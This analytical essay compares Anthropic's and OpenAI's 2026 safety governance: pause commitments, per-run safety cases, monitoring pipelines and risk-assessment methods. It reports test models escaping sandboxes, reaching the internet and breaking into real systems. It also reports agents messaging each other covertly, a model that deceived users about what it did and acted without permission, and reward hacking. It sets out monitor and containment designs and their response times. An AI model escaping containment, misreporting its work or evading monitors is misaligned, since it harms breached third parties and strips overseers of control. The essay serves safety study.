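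Anthropic still promises to delay training or release in two cases, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

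Much therefore depends on the definition of "highly capable". Under version 3.4, Anthropic would apply the term if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a case in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, a ninefold effective increase (3 × 3). Doubling the rate of progress would produce two years' growth in one, so the increase would be 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

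Anthropic added in July that the speed test measures only the total rate of progress. If AI made research dramatically faster while other factors slowed it by the same amount, the total rate would not change and the test would not be met. Anthropic reasons that progress would then probably continue at its existing pace. But AI could be doing a large share of the company's research by that point, and neither promise to delay would apply.

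GovAI objects that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic would have faced scrutiny and perhaps regulation if it had broken the commitment, and pausing would have been a credible warning of danger. Publishing a Risk Report in which Anthropic judged the danger too high but defended going ahead would not have the same effect. GovAI also fears that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports.

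Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts that its biggest change is the move away from an implied pause. He defends the move partly by arguing that the strictest security is not yet achievable, and he thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely. GovAI responds that Anthropic should then campaign harder for regulation, since by Anthropic's own argument no company can solve the problem alone.

GovAI nonetheless came to view the change more favourably. It had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception in the footnote had made the promise to pause conditional from the start. GovAI thinks dropping the promise openly was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it and relying on the exception, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate the risk it was adding.

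This is persuasive about an open-ended pause that might last for years, but less so about smaller promises that Anthropic could keep. GovAI itself suggests committing to a minimum level of staffing or investment for safety goals, and requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

Anthropic now puts pressure on itself through the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals, instead of the old threat to stop training. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to report its progress and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it. By April 2026 it had met the goal of launching ambitious security research projects, and it replaced this rather easy target with more detailed ones.

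A harder goal was for Anthropic to find ways around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the combined participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic compared an automated system with the results of bounties run between April and September. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have clearly missed it, which counts in the Roadmap's favour. But Anthropic made and judged the comparison itself, so GovAI's complaint about self-reporting still applies.

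### Did the policy require the training delays of 2026?

In a post of 31 August 2026, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk RL environments (the settings in which a model practises its tasks) for several weeks. Version 3.4 has no rule about RL environments and no threshold for automatically suspending one. The Responsible Scaling Officer's authority to approve or refuse decisions about a model's development allows Anthropic to pause but does not require it to.

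Anthropic then delayed a whole training run to improve its next model's alignment and the security of the model's weights. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that pretraining would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei explains that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard than it then met. Smaller research projects continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), and Anthropic planned to extend the delay if the improvements were not good enough by January.

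Anthropic's own statement is the only evidence outsiders have for the original date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical personal newsletter, reports that the company's stock-market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. Its author accepts that there was some delay, since a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

Version 3.4 does not seem to have required this delay either. Both of its promises to delay depend on a "highly capable" model. Amodei also said American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up. He presented the delay as a voluntary step, which the policy allows.

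Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) complicates this conclusion. On 19 November, this AI-written article on a Swedish news site relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic would have had a "highly capable" model by its own definition. Even then, it would have had to delay only if the evidence about its competitors also met one of the two conditions.

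Version 2.2 could have forced a pause if a new model needed stronger security than the company had, and Anthropic's stated reason for the delay is similar. Outsiders could read the version 2.2 condition in advance, whereas in 2026 Anthropic chose both the standard and when to apply it. The delay is also relevant to the collective action argument, because it suggests that a leading developer can tolerate a six-week delay on its own. It does not show that one could wait for years, and Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

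Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day delay after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Safety and security research can go ahead once Anthropic has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. This restriction is narrower than the ten-day rule proposed on LessWrong, which would allow only safety testing of a new snapshot.

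Amodei wants the law to go further than his company's policy. According to Mynavi News, he proposes compulsory risk assessments when a developer starts training a new frontier model, when it starts using one internally, and at release. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, an upcoming training run does not trigger a Risk Report or off-cycle analysis.

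## Why did OpenAI add a safety case for each frontier training run?

OpenAI adopted something close to Amodei's proposal for new training runs two months before he published it. Its guidelines of 28 September 2026 describe the written safety argument it wants before anyone continues a frontier RL run. By then, OpenAI's agents had twice got out of environments meant to keep them off the internet, and the Preparedness Framework had done little to restrict the experiment in which this first happened.

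### What the framework missed in July

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment it had cut off from the internet. The models got around the controls, reached the internet, and broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Agents OpenAI had meant to keep apart also left one another messages on a shared internal service. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, similar in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI, which later called the incident a "warning shot", investigated with the security company CrowdStrike, and METR and Redwood Research published their own findings.

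Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework barely covered experiments of this kind. It required protection against a High model's own actions only before large-scale internal use, and a test in a sealed environment happens before that. Its stricter rules for development did not apply because OpenAI had not yet designated any model Critical. The framework also had no threshold for long-range autonomy.

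The framework also relied on OpenAI's staff to judge correctly what a model could do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The model that escaped was a research model under evaluation, so it fell into neither category.

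A capability threshold is a poor tool for catching such mistakes, because the danger in July also depended on what the model could access and whether anyone was monitoring it. A safety case covers all of these factors, since it is an argument about a particular activity in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training and fine-tuning as development.

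A safety case also shifts the burden of proof. Under a threshold, training continues unless staff find that the model has become too dangerous, whereas a safety case requires them to show that the run is safe enough before it goes ahead. Staff may still underestimate the danger, but they have to defend their estimate to someone first.

### The pauses of August and September

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work case by case to decide what could resume. On 18 August, it disclosed that it had also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold while staff studied the model's behaviour and tested the safeguards in smaller runs. According to its *Path to Astra*,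 OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

OpenAI slowed down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. In its announcement, OpenAI said it needed time to meet its rising standards for monitoring, alignment and security. It did not cite version 2's rule on halting the development of Critical models. Some Astra training and testing already met the new security requirements, but a significant number of other workloads remained paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first.

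OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. From 7 August, it monitored every use of Astra with tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of suspicious activity. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour even if OpenAI met both targets.

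OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) that it monitors. Constantin describes this as "a fifth of the machine", which is an overstatement because the 20% applies only to inference. Suppose an RL run uses 100 units of compute, 60 to have the model attempt tasks and 40 to adjust its weights. Monitoring would add 20% of 60, or 12 units. The real figure varies considerably between workloads.

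The new monitoring soon caught a real escape. On 20 September, an agent working on a training task involving search found a gap in the network controls and sent a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the work only after two and a half hours. Detection was well within OpenAI's target, but if this was one of the most serious alerts, stopping the agent took far longer than OpenAI had said it should.

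OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, a halt of 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It used the time to find the cause and add blocks at two independent layers, so that a single gap should no longer be enough. OpenAI later cited the pause as an example of a costly choice it had to make without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic had cited the same uncertainty about rivals to argue against promising to pause.

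### GPT-6.1 Astra

During the September pause, OpenAI also cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model whose training it had not halted. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. It did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

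Version 2 has no High or Critical threshold for either fault. OpenAI judged this one project on its merits, comparing the model with its predecessor and concluding that it was not good enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented this as a normal business decision, since the model would not have been good for users.

But OpenAI still hopes to put GPT-6.1 Astra's base model through more RL and build later GPT-6 models from it. The people who run that training may encounter GPT-6.1 Astra's faults even though customers will not, and a review that covers only releases would not protect them. OpenAI's new guidelines cover this training stage.

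### What the case for a run has to show

OpenAI divides the guidelines into technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. The technical part covers what the model will learn during the run, what it could reach if it misbehaved, and how staff would notice the misbehavior.

RL can teach a model *reward hacking*, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that OpenAI wants people and AI agents to check the training data, and agents to find and repair flawed tasks. It also wants to adjust the graders, the programs that score the model, to penalise reward hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set "blocking thresholds" for this. Automated graders should not see the model's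 step-by-step reasoning. If they scored it, the model could learn to hide its intentions from monitors that read the same reasoning.

To test containment, OpenAI wants developers to take snapshots of the model from frontier training runs and have them attack the sandbox (the sealed environment in which the model works), the infrastructure around it and every service the model could access. Developers must first check that this test is safe. Using current snapshots makes sense because a sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain one that is better at hacking. Developers should also store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.

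Monitoring should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. This guards against delays when a reviewer is asleep or overwhelmed, but it would probably not have shortened the September incident, because someone began checking the alert within three minutes.

After a serious incident, OpenAI wants researchers to find out how training produced the behaviour. They can remove a suspected cause and see whether the behaviour disappears, or put the model in the same situation many times. Staff should receive regular updates and be able to request the original records. OpenAI wants to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

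thezvi wants OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This seems right. A blocked attempt does no harm, but it shows that the model was willing to try, so it weakens any part of the safety case that relies on alignment. In November, OpenAI said it investigates whenever a safeguard fails, whether or not anyone suffers harm. This would still leave out an attempt that the safeguards stopped as intended.

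### Who can stop a run

After a team writes its case, another team member writes a dissent to find holes in the argument and give an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

This is stricter than the procedure in version 2. A majority of reviewers cannot outvote one who objects. The leaders in charge of a run must also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants to include this in their performance reviews. A research leader who gains from finishing a run quickly would then also get a worse review for a careless safety case.

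However, the research head or vice-president who reviews the case may also be in charge of the run. That leaves two veto holders with less of a stake in the run, both of them senior managers at the same company. thezvi would prefer to spread the vetoes across more levels than senior management, including the board and technical staff.

The board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to read the case, and auditors should have enough access to check it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI has engaged four outside groups to assess its models and describes their work as "complementing our safety cases". None of these outsiders is on the list of people with a veto.

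A safety case can also fail after reviewers approve it. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing all affected runs at once. It also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, because the model might have produced training data or graded another model's work, and pausing its own run would not undo either.

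### How close this comes to a real safety case

OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and, for now, asks for structured safety documentation. It doubts that it can make safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. Nuclear engineers can draw on decades of experience with similar reactors, whereas OpenAI's staff must make a safety case for a model whose behaviour will change during the run. By 18 November, the company was listing safety cases among the processes it had already introduced, which is a firmer description than September's but does not show how good the cases are.

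The guidelines also apply only to RL, so neither pretraining nor internal deployment requires a safety case. OpenAI said it was already putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them.

thezvi thinks that carrying them out in full would put OpenAI far ahead of its current position, but that it would not amount to an adequate safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, doubts that the company takes enough care at its present pace. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his view that developers need several layers of protection and "careful, time-consuming planning", so that one human error does not lead to disaster. The dissent and the three vetoes provide some of these layers. They will not provide much if reviewers have to read a long case in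 the few days before a launch.

### The reviews between stages

On 18 November, OpenAI described a wider process that also covers how a model is used after training. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to external deployment. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or hold back the release.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before it enters the stage |
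|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A sandbox with no live internet | Containment and monitoring | Safety documentation before a frontier RL run continues |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour |
| External deployment | Many more users, tasks and settings | Alignment, filters and investigation of suspicious users | More safety tests, with outside testers for the most capable models |

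OpenAI gives three reasons for the strict controls on research. The models have not completed the safety training and reviews needed for release. Researchers sometimes use them on a much larger scale than customers do, as when they ran 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. And during training, a model takes vast numbers of actions that no person examines individually.

The research controls now address the September incident more directly. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the work without waiting for someone to assess the alert. For other problems, staff can use Control Room, a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built an off switch into an experiment. Staff needed hours to stop the agent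 in September. Control Room would remove most of that delay if the agent was hard to shut down, but almost none of it if staff spent the time deciding what to do.

OpenAI's earlier procedures covered the move to internal deployment least well. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company regards this move as a major change in risk, because the model's actions can then directly affect OpenAI's own development systems. Before the move, staff test whether the model evades security restrictions, and they replay records of past programming work to see how it would behave. They also install the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that the public product uses. Before an external release, they review any alerts from the internal period, which gives them evidence from real work as well as tests.

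OpenAI is less clear about who has to approve each move. It writes only that the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee "may" be involved, so a model could pass a review without either body examining it. The Safety Advisory Group has a more definite role after an incident. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose the incident, and if people disagree, the group decides.

### The missing framework

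OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, and to better account for the environments in which models operate, which were a large part of the problem in July. OpenAI has not said whether the framework it is writing for safety cases will be the same document.

OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no rewritten framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so as far as outsiders can tell, version 2 is still current. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second standing policy written partly to comply with European law, says the company will keep using the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Until the new version appears, the rules for training are spread across several posts, and nobody outside the company can check which are binding or how much evidence is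 enough for a run to continue.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later suggested tying safety cases more closely to thresholds, with developers proving they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed level of capability. According to InfoCom, proof for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. That level would depend on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and on other evaluations.

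Perplexity is a numerical measure, but Pachocki concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Those gains matter a great deal in RL, so a trigger based on perplexity has the same weakness as one based on effective compute. Requiring a safety case for every frontier RL run avoids this problem because nobody has to measure the model to know that a review is due.

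### What one case can reuse from another

OpenAI has made run-by-run review part of a standing framework, though it has not finished writing the framework down. The procedure stays the same for every run, but reviewers have to decide each time whether the safety case's argument holds. A team will be able to reuse much of an earlier safety case if it checks that the evidence still applies.

| Part of the case | What a team can reuse | What it has to do again |
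|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Methods for checking tasks and testing models | Check new tasks and graders, and test the current model |
| Containment | The sandbox, network barriers and secure records | Attack them with the latest snapshots, and check any new tool |
| Monitoring | Detectors, alert deadlines and Control Room | Confirm that the detectors work on this model |
| Approval | The reviewers' roles, the veto and the format of the dissent | Write a new dissent and make a new decision |

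Suppose a team finishes an RL run that taught a model to write code and then plans another in which the same model will use a search tool. The team can keep the sandbox description and most of the monitoring. But the search tool gives the model a new way out of the sandbox, so the old containment tests are no longer sufficient. The team also needs new evidence of alignment, because the first run changed the model.

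Reuse also has a drawback, because a single flaw in a sandbox shared by ten runs can invalidate all ten safety cases and force OpenAI to pause the runs. Separate environments would limit the damage, but staff would have to secure and test each one.

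## What does routine assessment gain, and what does it lose?

A developer that settles a question once for many models saves work and holds every model to the same standard. It also repeats any mistake across all of them, as with the shared sandbox. Most arguments about routine assessment concern how closely the next model and the setting it runs in resemble those the developer has already examined.

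### Less repeated work

Safety engineers have traditionally written each safety case from scratch. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this cannot continue for AI, because models change too quickly and many teams have never written a safety case. It proposes templates that match each type of claim with the argument and evidence needed to support it. For instance, a team might claim that a new model is at least as safe as its predecessor on tests of misuse, then fill in the test results.

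Google DeepMind saves work more directly. Even when a later version of a model has changed enough to need a new assessment, staff can skip any step where the previous assessment is "still appropriate", under a rule quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Someone has to establish that it is still appropriate, and a similar average score is weak evidence of that. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to test questions. Across 32 model-benchmark pairs, the typical net change in score was under one percentage point, but the typical change on individual questions was nearly seven points, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The experiment changed the questions, not the model, but updating a model could produce the same pattern. If the losses were on dangerous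 requests, the average score would not show them.

*RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models safely, recommends testing every update on a permanent set of old cases as well as on fresh ones. Staff then measure how often the new version chooses a different outcome from the old one:

*D* = the share of requests on which the two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering or refusing.

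Suppose both versions refuse 950 of 1,000 dangerous requests, but the new one answers 20 that the old one refused and refuses 20 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is unchanged, yet *D* is 40/1,000, or 4%. Staff can read those 40 cases and decide whether the 20 new answers matter. They also have to score the content of the answers, because *D* stays the same if the new model answers the same request more dangerously.

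Routine assessment saves some work, but less than it first appears to, because someone still has to run the tests on each new model and read the results.

### Safeguards prepared in advance

A threshold written years ahead gives engineers a target to work towards, whereas a review that starts with the project may leave them only a few weeks to prepare. Anthropic counts the pressure to meet such targets among the past successes of its policy. But a permanent framework does not guarantee preparation, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had worked out safeguards for its highest level before dangerous models came close to it.

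As a remedy, *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that the developer sketch its eventual safety argument while still designing the model, and look for claims it cannot support. For example, if the argument relies on monitors that catch an agent before it reaches the internet, and nobody has tested such monitors, staff know before training begins that they need to build and test them.

This works only for safeguards that somebody knows how to build. The same paper accepts that nobody yet knows how to reliably ensure that models with much more dangerous abilities are safe, and that work on such models should wait until somebody does. If a sketch has a gap that cannot be filled, that is a reason not to start the training run.

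### The same standard for every model

Fixed standards make it harder for a company to excuse a model because it is eager to have it, but an error in the standards affects every model assessed under them. Lee and colleagues describe a common argument with two premises: the system follows the developer's safety framework, and no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risk. Staff who assess a new model check the first premise. The argument depends mostly on the second, and in a routine process nobody may check it again. *Safety cases for frontier AI* therefore requires the developer to justify the framework itself, including why a model below every threshold is safe enough.

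On the other hand, outsiders can examine a shared argument once for all the models it covers. METR did this with the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, even allowing for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR thought was poor evidence because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. If Anthropic had used the same survey in several system cards, reviewers would have had to find the fault in each one.

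### Internal models and combined risk

The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it is more capable than Claude Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, so a process that assessed models only at release would have missed it.

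This is an advantage over release reviews, but not over every kind of project review. OpenAI's review before internal deployment would also cover such a model, before staff began using it. The periodic report adds a public account, which an internal review does not have to produce.

Routine assessment can also account for the combined risk of several models, which separate reviews would miss. Suppose a company runs ten models, each with a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and its limit for any one model is 2%. Every model passes. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If all ten share one weakness and fail only together, the chance is 1%, but any failure would involve all ten models at once. Reviewers who assess only one model can't distinguish these cases, because the difference depends on what the models have in common.

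A company-wide review can also find faults that aren't specific to one model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on the contractors' chats until April 2026. A test of the model and its filter could have gone perfectly throughout those eleven months, because finding the fault required checking every route by which people reached the model.

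### Lessons carried forward

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares AI safety cases with practice in fields with established safety engineering, such as aerospace and nuclear power. Organisations in those fields record such faults in a *hazard log*, a running list of hazards and the actions assigned to reduce them. The log lets a new team start from what earlier teams learned, even if everyone from those teams has left.

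However, a log contains only what someone has noticed. Three Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated, and the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic started reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. That disclosure, rather than Anthropic's own routine, seems to have prompted the review.

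### Evidence that ages between reports

Anthropic released five models between 9 June and 28 September 2026 (Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), on average just under 28 days apart. At that pace, it would release six or seven models in a six-month interval between Risk Reports, and three or four even if the interval were three months.

Writing and reviewing a report also takes time. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published on 28 October 2025, covered the risk from the company's models as of that summer. The evidence ran largely to 20 August, when staff finished the main draft and sent it to reviewers (Anthropic, 2025), so the evidence was about ten weeks old when the report was published.

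Outside review adds delay. METR (2026) reviewed the February report, covering Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but when it published the review on 8 May, Anthropic's staff had already been using the more capable Mythos Preview for more than ten weeks. The August report was quicker. It had a coverage date of 15 July and was published on 14 August, but Opus 5 came out between those dates. thezvi comments that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

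System cards fill part of the gap, because each public model still gets its own tests. But there is no such update to the judgement about the company as a whole, which covers internal models and safeguards that many models share, so it becomes outdated.

The break-ins show how much can change within a few weeks. Anthropic began its search eight days after the coverage date and reported the three incidents on 30 July, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in another test. In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents.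 If Anthropic meant these incidents, it sensibly used evidence from after the coverage date. If they had come to light a month later, the "very low" rating might have stood until the next report.

More frequent reports would not have solved the whole problem. The first break-in happened in April, and Anthropic still didn't know about it when it released Fable 5 in June, so a review on the day of that release would have missed it too.

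A better remedy is for the developer to write down what would make its assessment expire. In an example from *Safety cases for frontier AI*, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better tools and prompts, and for extra training worth up to 10% of the compute used in pretraining. Beyond either limit, it needs a new safety case. Lee and colleagues, building on earlier proposals for software that keeps a safety case up to date, want to link claims to live measurements so that staff reopen a claim when those measurements change. Such a system would work well for a known quantity, such as how often a filter blocks dangerous requests. But it would not have revealed the April break-in unless someone had already thought to measure whether test environments were isolated.

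### Models that differ too much to share an analysis

A developer that assesses models in groups has to decide which ones belong together. Lee and colleagues give an example of reasoning by similarity, in which a developer infers that a new medical diagnosis tool is safe because it differs only in its interface from a tool that hospitals have used safely for two years. The two tools have the same architecture and data checks. Lee and colleagues warn that such analogies weaken as systems diverge in architecture or context. For an AI agent, the interface may be the most important difference, since it determines which tools and systems the agent can use.

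Under Reynolds's more careful test, an evaluator should compare five things before applying a finding from one case to another: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. For example, one version of a model might have been tested on short coding tasks, while another is about to run for days with access to a company's servers. The outcome of interest, sabotage, may be the same for both, but the object, the tasks, the conditions and the period all differ, and calling both versions "coding models" would hide these differences.

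Outsiders often cannot make the comparison. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes questions for auditors to ask, including whether the developer names the exact version it tested, whether anyone can match that version to the one customers use, and whether it repeats its safety tests after an update. A developer that cannot answer these questions also has no good basis for grouping its models.

### How small increases add up

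Suppose each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, and the developer does a full assessment only after a significant increase in risk, which it takes to be more than 25%. Whether a new model gets a full assessment then depends on which earlier model the developer compares it with.

| Successor | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the original | Compared with the last model fully assessed |
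|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | +10% | +10% | +10% |
| 2nd | +10% | +21% | +21% |
| 3rd | +10% | +33%, assess | +33%, assess |
| 4th | +10% | +46%, assess | +10% |
| 5th | +10% | +61%, assess | +21% |
| 6th | +10% | +77%, assess | +33%, assess |
| 7th | +10% | +95%, assess | +10% |
| 8th | +10% | +114%, assess | +21% |

If each successor is 10% riskier than the model before it, and the developer always compares a model with its predecessor, all eight successors pass as "not significantly riskier", although the eighth carries about 2.1 times the original risk (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). At Anthropic's recent pace, eight successors would take a little over seven months. If the developer instead compares each model with the original, the third successor and every later one get a full assessment.

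The last column is a compromise that needs fewer assessments. How it works depends on what counts as a full assessment. If an analysis in a system card is enough, as under Anthropic's current rule, the comparison can work much like the first column.

A fixed baseline also makes the increase easier to detect. Suppose the original model does something forbidden in 100 of 1,000 test runs and its successor does so in 110. Two equally risky models would differ by at least that much in nearly half of such comparisons, so staff could reasonably attribute the increase to chance. If the rate kept rising by 10% with each version, the eighth successor would do it in about 214 runs, which is too large an increase to attribute to chance. But staff would see that increase only if they had kept the original tests and results. The measure in *RADE* compares consecutive versions, so a developer worried about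 drift should also calculate it against the original. Developers still need new test cases, because a model may have learned the old ones in training.

Even a fixed baseline only triggers a review of the eighth model, and the reviewer may approve it. To stop the risk from rising, the developer also needs an absolute limit. If it refused any model with more than 1.5 times the original risk, it would stop at the fifth successor.

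### Box-ticking

Feakins and colleagues use the term *paper safety* for a safety case that only confirms a decision people have already made. They worry that AI developers could produce such cases, because developers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the work behind it.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the developer in a typical AI safety case argues at deployment that a model is safe because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and tests such as hitting an engine with a bird are one step among many. An equivalent AI case would begin before training, with choices about data and architecture, and continue until the developer retired the model. Feakins and colleagues also found a template that linked test results directly to the claim that a model posed no risk of novel cyberattacks,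 with no argument for why those results were enough.

This criticism also applies to case-by-case review. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting the assessment into parts such as a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. OpenAI's separate cases for RL runs have this weakness unless someone combines them. A standing assessment that follows a model throughout its life is closer to what the engineers recommend, provided staff keep working on it.

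Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence collected during development. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports that practitioners in other industries mostly consider safety cases effective, but that few studies have measured whether they are.

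Long routine reports may also encourage box-ticking. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long. The Next Web considered its most serious disclosure to be a gap in the biological-weapons filters, described in Section 4, but said most press coverage led with the new misalignment rating. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but a reader who checked only that the report existed and had a section on each threat would not have learned about it.

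### Who has to say no?

According to Feakins and colleagues, in established practice one person or body is the *risk owner*. After others have removed the hazards they can and reduced the rest, the risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulators generally expect risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the owner may stop only when the cost of further measures would grossly outweigh their benefit.

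A routine process can blur this responsibility. One team may build a filter and another may run the platform that should use it, while senior managers approve a report that covers both. Each has done its part, but nobody is responsible for a gap between the parts. Reynolds would have the developer name the evidence that bears on each assumption and the people who can supply it. Permanent roles can help, because an officer who stays in the job for years is easier to hold to account than a committee that met once.

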